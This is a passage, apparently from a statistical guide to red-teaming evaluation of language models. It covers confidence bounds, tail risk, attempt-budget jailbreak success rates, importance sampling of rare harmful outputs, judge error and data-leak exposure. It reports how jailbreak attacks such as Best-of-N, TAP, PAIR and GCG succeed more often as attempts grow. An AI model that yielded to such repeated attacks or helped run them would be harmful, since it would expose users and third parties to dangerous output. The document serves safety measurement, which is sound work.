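Suppose m independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)^m. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the rate:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m.

This approximation is the "rule of three". *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, reports an upper limit on the error rate of 0.07 for no errors in 41 cases and 0.13 for none in 22. The rule of three gives 0.073 and 0.136.

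For k failures in m trials, the exact limit comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to limit the share of attacks that a filter misses:

upper limit = the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution.

A single failure raises the limit noticeably. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports upper limits of 2.1% for one violation in 261 and 1.4% for one in 409. Those figures match the upper ends of two-sided intervals. The one-sided limits would be 1.8% and 1.2%.

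The limit applies to different quantities depending on what counts as a trial. Ten clean answers to one prompt show only that its p(x) is probably below 26%. One clean answer to each of 1,000 random prompts limits the mean failure rate to 0.3%. This also loosely limits the tail. The worst 1% of prompts can't contribute more than the whole mean, so their average failure rate is at most the mean divided by 0.01, or 30%. One thousand clean answers to the same 100 prompts would be weaker evidence, because they don't test any prompts outside those 100.

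### Too few answers per prompt

Estimating each p(x) from a few answers makes the tail look longer than it is, just as it inflates the maximum. The table below shows typical results when a tester runs all 2,000 prompts in the invented population.

| Answers per prompt | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 70% | 30% |
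| 100 | 1% | 62% | 25% |
| True value | 0.1% | 60% | 24% |

If the model answers each prompt ten times, about 20 prompts from families A to D fail once by chance, which gives each of them an estimated failure probability of 10%. These prompts and the eight from family E fill the top 1%, so the estimated 99th percentile is a hundred times the true value.

With one answer per prompt, every estimate is 0% or 100%. The estimated tail average is then the number of failures divided by 20, as long as there are no more than 20, and it adds no information beyond the mean. The flat model from the previous section, which fails on every prompt with probability 0.34%, would also produce about seven failures and an apparent tail average of 34%, although its true tail average is 0.34%. No statistical method can recover the tail of p(x) from a single answer per prompt.

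As with the maximum, drawing new answers removes most of the error. In the ten-answer test, the 20 prompts with the highest rates will almost always include all of family E. If the tester draws new answers to those 20 prompts and averages only the new results, the expected result is the true value of 24%.

### Prompt families as clusters

The sample-size formula assumes independent prompts, so it fails for a test made up of rewordings. Suppose a tester writes ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and all ten versions of a request produce the same result. The test has 300 prompts, which would be enough for the 99th percentile if they were independent, but only 30 independent draws. The chance of including at least one prompt from the worst 1% is therefore 26% instead of 95%.

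Taking a quantile across families is usually a mistake because there are too few families. With five, the 95th percentile is the value at rank 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, rounded up to 5, which is the maximum. The two differ only when there are at least 20 families. Some software interpolates between the two highest values, which obscures the problem. For the invented population, this would give 48%, which isn't the failure rate of any family.

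The right level depends on the use:

- Quantiles within a family suit a question about one kind of attack, such as how badly the model handles its worst persuasion prompts. Each family then needs enough prompts of its own.
- Quantiles across pooled prompts suit a forecast for traffic with a known mix. They depend on that mix. If someone writes 92 more family E prompts, the pooled 99th percentile jumps from 0.1% to 60%.
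- Quantiles across families make sense only when a tester has sampled dozens of families from some wider collection. With five or ten, it is clearer to list every family's rate and name the highest.

Confidence intervals should account for the same grouping. In a cluster bootstrap, the tester randomly draws, with replacement, as many source requests as the original test had. Each draw includes all of that request's rewordings and answers, and a request drawn twice counts twice. The tester recalculates the summary, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

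Resampling whole families works the same way but needs many families. With five, about a third of the resamples contain no family E, so their worst-case rate is 0.1% instead of 60%, and the interval runs from 0.1% to 60%. In that case, it is better to treat the five families as fixed, resample source requests within each, and make claims only about those five.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, which tested whether a model's internal signals could identify successful jailbreaks. They split the source prompts into training and test sets before creating paraphrases, translations and encoded versions, so variants of one prompt could not appear in both. Clustering by source made their intervals 0.94 times as wide as ordinary ones, which shows that clustering doesn't always widen an interval. They chose not to score each jailbreak family separately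 because three of the five families contained only two successes.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses the bootstrap because intervals based on a normal distribution are unsuitable for probabilities close to zero. But if a test has no failures, no resample has any either, and the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. Resampling also can't produce a prompt worse than the worst one tested. In these cases, the binomial limits and order-statistic intervals above are safer.

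### Quantile risk control

Snell and colleagues use order statistics to derive a guarantee that covers the mean, quantiles and tail averages together. They start with losses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible), drawn independently from the same distribution that the system will face in use.

The method sorts the n losses and bounds the share of the population at or below each one. If losses vary continuously, the share for the loss at rank i follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, whatever the distribution of the losses. The researchers use this to calculate a lower limit on the share at every rank, set so that all the limits hold at once with probability 1 − δ, typically 95%. They then assume that any unseen loss between two sorted values equals the higher of the two, and that any loss above the highest equals 1. The tail average of this worst plausible distribution is an upper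 limit on the true tail average. Because all the limits hold at once, an auditor can choose a different measure afterwards without losing the guarantee.

The guarantee gets looser in the tail. Snell and colleagues tested it on image-based object recognition with several ways of setting the limits. The table shows the tightest guarantee they obtained for each measure.

| Measure | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss |
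|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Tail average | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The guaranteed tail average is twice the actual one. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) likewise finds that the original approach often overestimates risk. Some of this excess is unavoidable without further assumptions. With 1,000 prompts, by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the population could have losses above the highest one observed, and all of those losses could be 1. That possibility alone adds 30 percentage points to the limit on the average of the worst 1%. Reducing this addition to one point would take about 30,000 prompts.

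If a language model's loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a tail average gives no information beyond the mean, as in the one-answer test above. It becomes useful with a graded loss, such as a severity score, because it then describes the most severe answers. These don't necessarily come from the prompts most likely to fail, which form a different tail.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply the idea to choosing among several prompts for a model. The developer calculates an upper limit on the chosen risk measure for each prompt and compares these limits instead of average scores. Snell and colleagues keep such a comparison valid by dividing δ by the number of candidates, which protects against the lucky winners described in the previous section. Zollo and colleagues tested their approach on chat, medical summaries and code generation, and extended the limits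 to cases where the inputs change after release.

### Controlling the tail during deployment

Attackers adapt, so the assumption that future prompts resemble past ones is often false. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need this assumption. The method uses conformal inference, a group of techniques that set thresholds from observed errors without modelling how the data arise. It adjusts a filter after every round, so it controls the tail average as well as measuring it.

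The method relies on another formula for the tail average, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over c of c + (1/α) × average of max(p(x) − c, 0).

The quantile is the value of c that minimizes the formula. In the invented population with α = 1%, c = 0.001 gives 0.001 + 100 × 0.004 × 0.599 = 0.24, as before. For a fixed c, the formula is an ordinary average, so a controller can update it one round at a time.

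In each round of the toxicity experiment, a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, generated several answers to a prompt. A classifier scored them, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The loss was the highest true toxicity among the remaining answers, or zero if none remained. The controller evaluated the formula using this loss and its current estimate of c, lowered the threshold if the result exceeded the target, and raised it otherwise. It then updated c.

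Chen and colleagues set a target of 0.1 for the average of the worst 15% of losses. They tested a stable stream of answers, one that grew more toxic over time, and one with sudden jumps. Excluding the first 100 rounds, the controller kept the tail average close to the target in all three. A fixed threshold, calibrated on 1,000 samples, filtered much more than necessary, which kept the average far below the target. The experiment was partly artificial, since the "human" toxicity scores came from an existing classifier and the filter used a deliberately biased version of it.

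The guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded losses, including one that an attacker chooses. After T rounds, the tail average of the losses so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. The constant grows quickly as the tail gets smaller. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas guarantee an excess below 0.1 only after more than 20,000 rounds when the tail is the worst 15% of losses, and after more than 600 million when it is the worst 1%. Results in the experiment were far better than this worst case. The method needs the true loss after every round, which few operators can measure for live traffic, and it gives no guarantee about the next answer.

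### Certified bounds for conversations

Many jailbreaks take several turns, and there are far too many possible conversations to test them all. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) therefore defines a probability distribution over conversations and samples from it. Its framework, C3LLM, takes 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime, and builds 100 related queries for each. Four rules for combining the queries give four distributions, one of which adapts to the model's refusals. For each goal and distribution, the paper samples 50 conversations, uses GPT-4o to judge the answers, and calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer.

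The table shows, for models available in 2025, the median interval across goals under whichever distribution gave the highest one.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
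| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

One catastrophic conversation in 50 gives a confidence interval of 0.1–10.6% for the rate of catastrophic conversations. If all 50 are clean, the upper limit is still 7.1%, and lowering it to 1% would take 368 clean conversations. The test is therefore much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

NWQuantum's *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, an account by some of the researchers, presents the framework as a response to the lack of confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks. But each interval bounds an average failure rate under one stated distribution, so an attacker who finds a better sequence of queries can exceed that bound. The medians in the table also leave out the tail across goals, since about half the goals have higher intervals. The goal with the highest interval may not be the worst one, because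 each model has 272 intervals and up to 5% of them may miss the true value by chance. The intervals also don't account for errors by the judge.

### Training on the tail average

A developer can also use the tail average as a training target. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the average reward a scoring model gives to the answers. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) instead focused training increasingly on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch, using GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now very old models. They report that this led to less negative and toxic text than ordinary RLHF, with the largest gains on the riskiest prompts. The average over all prompts also improved.

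According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that concentrate on bad outputs usually lower average performance somewhat, and training on CVaR tends to need many samples because bad answers become rare as the model improves. They instead train a second model to find low-reward answers, then train the main model to make those answers less likely. In a toy test with one prompt and two-token answers, ordinary training soon stopped reducing the probability of bad outputs, while their method kept reducing it and barely lowered the average reward.

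A training objective may use the tail of answers to each prompt rather than the tail across prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst fraction of answers to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. Users can choose the fraction after training, and the paper reports that one such model performs about as well as separate models trained for each fraction.

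On the invented population, with failures scored 1 and α = 1%, Liu and colleagues' measure would be 10% for each prompt in families A to D, 100% for each prompt in family E, and 10.4% overall. Eliminating every failure in families A to D would cut the overall figure to 0.4% but leave the average over the worst 1% of prompts at 24%. Making family E as safe as the others would cut that average to 0.1% but lower Liu and colleagues' measure only to 10%.

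## Measuring small failure probabilities by repeated sampling

Computing quantiles and tail averages requires an estimate of p(x) for every prompt. Ten answers are enough for a rough estimate when p(x) is 0.6, but far too few when it is 0.001. Such small probabilities still matter because an attacker can retry after a refusal.

### Failure within k attempts

Suppose an attacker may draw k answers to prompt x before the attack counts as having failed. This number is the attempt budget. If the answers are independent, the earlier formula for ordinary traffic applies, with p(x) in place of the mean failure rate:

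chance of at least one failure in k answers = 1 − (1 − p(x))^k.

If the model fails on prompt x with probability p(x) in each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is roughly k × p(x) while this product is well below 1. In that range, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance. With more attempts, the chance levels off towards 100%. A prompt with p(x) = 0.001 has a 1% chance of causing a failure within 10 attempts, 9.5% within 100 and 63% within 1,000.

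For a set of prompts, the tester works out this chance for each prompt and then averages:

failure rate within k attempts = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k.

Jailbreak papers usually call this ASR@k, and some papers that test whether a model has forgotten its training data call it leak@k. The order of the two steps matters because putting the mean failure rate into the formula can overestimate the risk from repeating one prompt, as shown earlier. The table compares the invented population with the flat model, which fails on every prompt with probability 0.34%.

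| Attempts per prompt | Invented population | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 97% |

The invented population does better here because most of its failures come from eight prompts that usually fail within two tries. Once one of those prompts has failed, further attempts at it don't raise the rate.

Two models can also swap rank as k, the number of attempts per prompt, grows. Suppose model A always fails on 5 prompts out of 100 and never on the rest, while model B has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt, A's failure rate is 5% and B's is 1%. A's rate stays at 5% with more attempts, while B's passes it at six attempts and reaches 9.6% at ten and 63% at 100.

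The ranking of real attacks can change with the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and text augmentation. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt, but text augmentation was ahead by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 93% for text augmentation and 75% for ADV-LLM.

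### Estimating the rate from recorded answers

A tester who has recorded n answers to a prompt, c of them failures, could substitute c/n for p(x) in the formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average because the formula's result rises more slowly as p(x) grows, so overestimating p(x) raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If p(x) = 0.1 and n = 10, the true chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 41%, but the plug-in estimate averages 35%.

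An unbiased estimate comes from counting subsets. The tester considers every way of choosing k of the n recorded answers and calculates the share of these choices that include at least one failure:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one failure in ten answers and k = 5, half of the possible choices include the failure, so the estimate is 50%. The plug-in estimate would be 41%. Feng and colleagues trace the formula to a 2021 paper on programs written by language models, where it gave the chance that at least one of k programs was correct.

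Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. When k = n, the estimate for a single prompt is either 0% or 100%, and only the average over many prompts is informative. The formula also applies only when n ≥ k, so a tester with 100 answers per prompt can't use it to estimate the failure rate within 1,000 attempts.

### What counts as an attempt

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Many attacks break this assumption because they use each refusal to write the next prompt. A tester can still measure the share of requests for which such an attack succeeds within k attempts, but only by running the attack.

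*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests by the number of calls they made to the target model. Each answer from the model counted as one call, and most attacks could make up to 100 calls per request, stopping at the first success. On Llama-3.1-8B, the TAP attack had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for the Best-of-N attack. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. TAP still used fewer calls on average, 16 against 27, because its successes came earlier. On gpt-oss-120b the final gap was much wider, with 71.0% for Best-of-N and 22.5% for TAP.

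Some attacks also have a limited number of attempts. CodeAttack has eight fixed templates, which together succeeded on 95.5% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B. In a comparison at 100 calls, it looks no better than Best-of-N, even though it never makes more than eight calls per request. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of calls.

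In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured an attack's budget in computation rather than calls, using trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs) as the unit. They plotted success against average computation per request and found the computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench.

| Attack | Success within 10 steps | TFLOPs to reach 50% |
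|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 400 |
| PAIR | 97% | 39 |
| JailBroken | 94% | 23 |

PAIR is slightly stronger than JailBroken when compared by number of steps. However, JailBroken reaches the halfway point with about 60% of the computation PAIR requires, and GCG requires ten times as much as PAIR.

Comparisons between models of different sizes need more care. The computation GCG needed to reach 50% rose from 20 TFLOPs on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 400 TFLOPs on the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of this twentyfold rise comes from the larger model's size. By the paper's formula, each step takes about 14 times the computation on a model with 14 times the parameters, so GCG did not need many more steps against the larger model.

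He and colleagues object that outsiders can't know how much computation a closed model uses per answer. They add that providers limit calls and may suspend accounts that send repeated harmful requests, which makes calls the scarcer resource. That seems right for attacks through a public interface, but when the weights are public, nobody limits calls, and computation is the more natural budget.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

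The largest direct measurements here come from the experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier, which used 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure.

| Model | Requests that failed, one greedy answer | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 answers |
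|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. In repeated sampling, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request.

The greedy answers used temperature 0 and the 10,000 samples used temperature 1.0, so some of the increase between the columns may come from the change in temperature. A single answer at temperature 1.0 would be a better baseline for measuring the effect of repetition alone.

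The last column is roughly the share of requests with a failure probability above one in 10,000. A request with exactly that probability has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 answers. If a request has no failures in 10,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure probability. Even this resolution required more than three million answers per model.

Repeated sampling also helps testers find jailbreaks. Beyer, Scholten and others, cited by Angell and colleagues, found that drawing several answers to each candidate prompt makes attacks more successful and more efficient. A search that draws only one answer per prompt will discard many prompts that work some of the time.

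### Importance sampling

Estimating a small failure probability p by counting failures is slow because the estimate's accuracy depends on the number of failures seen. With n sampled answers, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(n × p). A tester needs about 100 failures to reduce it to 10%, which takes about a million answers when p = 0.0001.

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester draws answers from a second model on which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the second model. J(y) is 1 if the judge calls y a failure and 0 otherwise. For n answers drawn from the second model,

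estimate of p(x) = (1/n) × sum of [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × J(y).

The ratio P/Q is the weight of an answer. If the second model gives a failing answer 500 times as often as the target does, that answer counts as 1/500 of a failure. The second model produces each answer with probability Q, so multiplying by P/Q cancels Q, and the expected result is the sum of P(y | x) × J(y), which is p(x).

Suppose the target fails with probability 0.001, the second model fails half the time, and every harmful answer is 500 times as likely on the second model. Among 100 answers from the second model, about 50 are failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.001. The standard error is about 10% of the true probability. Counting failures among the target's own answers would take about 100,000 answers to reach the same precision.

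In practice the weights are uneven, so the saving is much smaller. Some failures typical of the target may be rare on the second model. Most sets of samples then miss them and the estimate is too low, while the occasional set that includes one gives it an enormous weight. If the target can give a harmful answer that the second model never gives, drawing more samples will not fix the estimate. A good second model therefore fails often but otherwise writes much like the target.

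Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, altering each target model to make failures more common. They tried alterations of different strengths on a tenth of the requests and kept the one expected to give the least variable estimates. Their results matched those of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. In tests on harmless prompts that might draw flattery or invented facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

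The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Ten failures in 10,000 direct samples give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, so the benchmark is imprecise at that level, and the researchers left out requests with no failures. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². A tester would need about 200 billion direct samples to expect one failure at that rate, so the figure is best read as "too small to measure". The high estimates have more support, because failures turned up sooner when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates.

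The method needs access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. The tests covered only single-turn requests to models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

### Forecasting larger attempt budgets

A tester can estimate the failure rate within 1,000 attempts from the distribution of p(x) across prompts, without a precise p(x) for each one. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), assumes that this is a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given β, a smaller α makes p(x) close to zero for more prompts.

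Under this assumption, the average of (1 − p)^k has an exact formula, which for large k gives

failure rate within k attempts ≈ 1 − A × k^(−α), where A = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. After k attempts, the prompts that have never failed are mostly those with a failure probability p(x) below about 1/k. When 1/k is close to zero, a Beta distribution puts a share of prompts proportional to (1/k)^α in that range, so the share that has never failed shrinks as a power of k.

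A larger α means that risk grows faster with extra attempts. This follows from the paper's formula, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. For the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini described above, the fitted α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for text augmentation. Halving the share of unbroken requests takes about 76 times as many attempts with ADV-LLM but only 6.5 times as many with text augmentation. The fitted distributions also reproduce ADV-LLM's early lead, with means of 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for text augmentation.

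To fit the model, the tester draws n answers for each request, counts the failures, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. This allows for noise in the counts, since a request with no failures in 100 answers could easily have p = 0.005. In the version that usually worked best, the tester then starts from the measured rate within n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

forecast for k attempts = 1 − (1 − rate within n attempts) × (n/k)^α.

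If 80% of requests fail within 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4, or 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They drew 10,000 real attempts per request for each combination, applied SABER to a random 100 of them, and compared its forecasts with the actual success rates within 1,000 attempts. The table shows some results for GPT-4.1-mini, alongside the plug-in estimate from the same 100 attempts.

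| Attack and judge | Actual | Plug-in | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation, general-purpose model as judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1, HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

Over all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. The plug-in error is large because the method assigns a failure probability of zero to any request with no failures in 100 attempts.

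For a fixed total number of answers, spreading them over more requests often reduces the error. With about 800 answers in total, the average error was 2.98 points for 80 requests with ten answers each, 3.46 for 40 requests with 20 each, and 3.42 for 159 requests with five each. The differences are small, but they suggest that about ten answers per request is a reasonable choice when requests are plentiful.

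SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are fairly easy cases, since 200 attempts is already a large share of each total. Feng and colleagues have released the method as a Python package that gives confidence intervals with its forecasts.

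The forecasts depend on an assumption about requests with p(x) far below 1/n, which n answers can't measure. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical check of the Beta distribution at the 5% level. The other three had either borderline results or too many requests that almost never or almost always failed. SABER's forecasts for those three were still much better than the plug-in estimates.

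If some requests can never cause a failure, for example because a filter always blocks them, SABER will overestimate the risk once k is large enough. Its Beta distribution gives no request a failure probability of exactly zero, so the forecast failure rate always approaches 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction of requests never cause a failure, and the rate then levels off below 100%. But a limited test can't distinguish a request that never causes a failure from one that causes a failure once in a million attempts.

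SABER can also forecast too little. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider attacks strong enough to give even the safest prompts some minimum chance of failure. The share of unbroken prompts then falls roughly as

k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν plays the role of α and e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe answer on any prompt. The exponential factor soon dominates. If every prompt fails at least 1% of the time, fewer than one in 20,000 will survive 1,000 attempts. In their experiments, the power law continued to hold under attack for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, but not for the weaker Llama-3.2-3B.

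The invented population has such a minimum, since every prompt in it fails at least 0.1% of the time. Its failure rate is 1.4% within 10 attempts and 9.9% within 100. Extending that trend as a power law forecasts 18% for 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 63%. Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors tend to be underestimates, and say that the cause still needs investigation. A developer should therefore treat a forecast as more likely to be too low than too high, and check it with as many attempts as they can run.

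### When repeated runs disagree

Results based on only a few attempts per prompt are also hard to reproduce. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue that a single answer is too little to evaluate a prompt reliably. They sampled ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and scored each answer from 0 to 1. They summarized the ten scores by their mean, which describes a typical attempt, and their maximum, which describes the best result an attacker gets in ten attempts.

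How much a test's failure rate varies between runs depends on how p(x) is spread over the prompts. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, one answer each, and a mean failure rate of 50%. If half the prompts always fail and the rest never do, every run gives 50%. If every prompt has p(x) = 0.5, the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of five percentage points. A tester has to repeat the test to tell these cases apart.

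The judge is another source of variation. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict on all k evaluations. If each of ten independent evaluations has a 0.6 probability of a harmful verdict, the chance of at least one is 99.99%, while the chance of all ten is 0.6%. The stricter rule suits a question about reliable jailbreaks, but it would badly understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

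Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so random variation in the judge's verdicts had caused it. Raising that temperature from 0 to 1 lowered success rates by as much as 54 points, from 86% to 32% for an attack called Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule.

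Changing the attack's random seed moved most results by up to 20 points, and one by 50. That comparison used only ten prompts, so a different outcome on one prompt moved the result by ten points, and we can infer little from it about larger tests. Changing the target model's temperature moved results by up to 18 points in no consistent direction. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers needn't report this temperature, because the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Their conclusion is hard to accept if the failure rate itself matters, because an 18-point change would hide the effect of many defences.

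### The floor set by the judge

A judge at temperature zero gives consistent verdicts, but they can still be wrong. A tester should expect to record a failure rate of TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The table shows this expected rate for a judge that catches every failure and has an FPR of 1%.

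| True p | Recorded rate | Share of recorded failures that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% | 99% |

When p falls below 0.01, the recorded rate hardly changes. Sampling more answers only measures the judge's false-alarm rate more precisely. Importance sampling has the same problem because it estimates the probability of an answer that the judge would flag.

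False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 63% of prompts within 1,000 attempts. SABER's forecasts carry the same error, since Feng and colleagues check them against the judge's verdicts. For text augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured attack success rate within 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one of their judges and 88.0% with the other.

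The data sometimes put an upper bound on the judge's false-positive rate. In the experiment with 10,000 answers per request, 82% of requests to Olmo-3-7B produced no flagged answers. If the false-positive rate were the same for every request, it could be no more than about two in 100,000. False positives at that rate could explain many of Olmo's recorded failures, but not the 74% recorded for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

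If the tester knows both error rates, solving the formula for p gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Correcting the recorded failure rate for the judge's errors works well when failures are common. If the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, a recorded rate of 50% stays at 50% after correction, and a recorded rate of 30% becomes 25%. The correction divides by TPR − FPR. This difference shrinks as the judge gets worse, which magnifies every other error, and it is zero for a judge no better than chance.

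For rare failures the correction is nearly useless, because the tester has to know the FPR very precisely. In the last row of the table, the recorded rate is 1.01% and the true p is 0.0001. If the tester believes the FPR is 0.99% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate doubles. If the tester believes it is 1.01%, the estimate falls to about zero, and any higher value makes it negative. People would have to label about a million harmless answers to bring the standard error of the FPR down to p. The FPR can also differ between models, attacks and defences, so labels collected for one may not be valid for another.

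Having people review the answers that the judge flags usually takes much less work. At p = 0.0001 and an FPR of 1%, a test with 100,000 answers produces about 1,010 flagged answers, ten of them real failures. Reviewing all 1,010 removes the false alarms, so the tester doesn't need to know the FPR. Ten confirmed failures give a 95% interval for p of roughly 0.00005 to 0.00018. The review doesn't find failures that the judge missed, so the tester still needs to estimate the TPR, but the result is much less sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the judge catches only 80% of real failures, the uncorrected estimate of p is too low by a fifth.

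A leak test that searches a model's answers for a long random password almost never finds a match by accident. A single match is therefore strong evidence of a leak, and the test can measure far smaller probabilities than a test for harmful help can. A match on a short secret, such as a two-digit number, is weaker evidence because the number can easily appear in an answer by coincidence.

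## Data leaks and the most exposed secret

A leak test has to report what happens to each secret as well as how often the model fails, because a leak harms the particular person whose medical record or password the model disclosed. That person gains nothing from the safety of everyone else's records, and a second leak of the same password adds little harm. When a model gives out instructions for a weapon, by contrast, it matters little which of a hundred similar requests produced them.

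### Risk per secret

Let p(x, s) be the chance that one answer to prompt x discloses secret s. An attacker can choose the prompt, so a natural figure for a single secret is its exposure:

exposure of s = the highest p(x, s) over a stated set of prompts.

The tester then has one number per secret and can summarize them with a mean, a quantile, a tail average or a maximum. Suppose two models each have access to 1,000 customer records. The even model discloses each record with probability 0.1% per attempt. The uneven model always discloses the same one record and never the others.

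| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest exposure | 0.1% | 100% |
| Expected records disclosed, one attempt at each | 1 | 1 |
| Expected records disclosed, 100 attempts at each | 95 | 1 |

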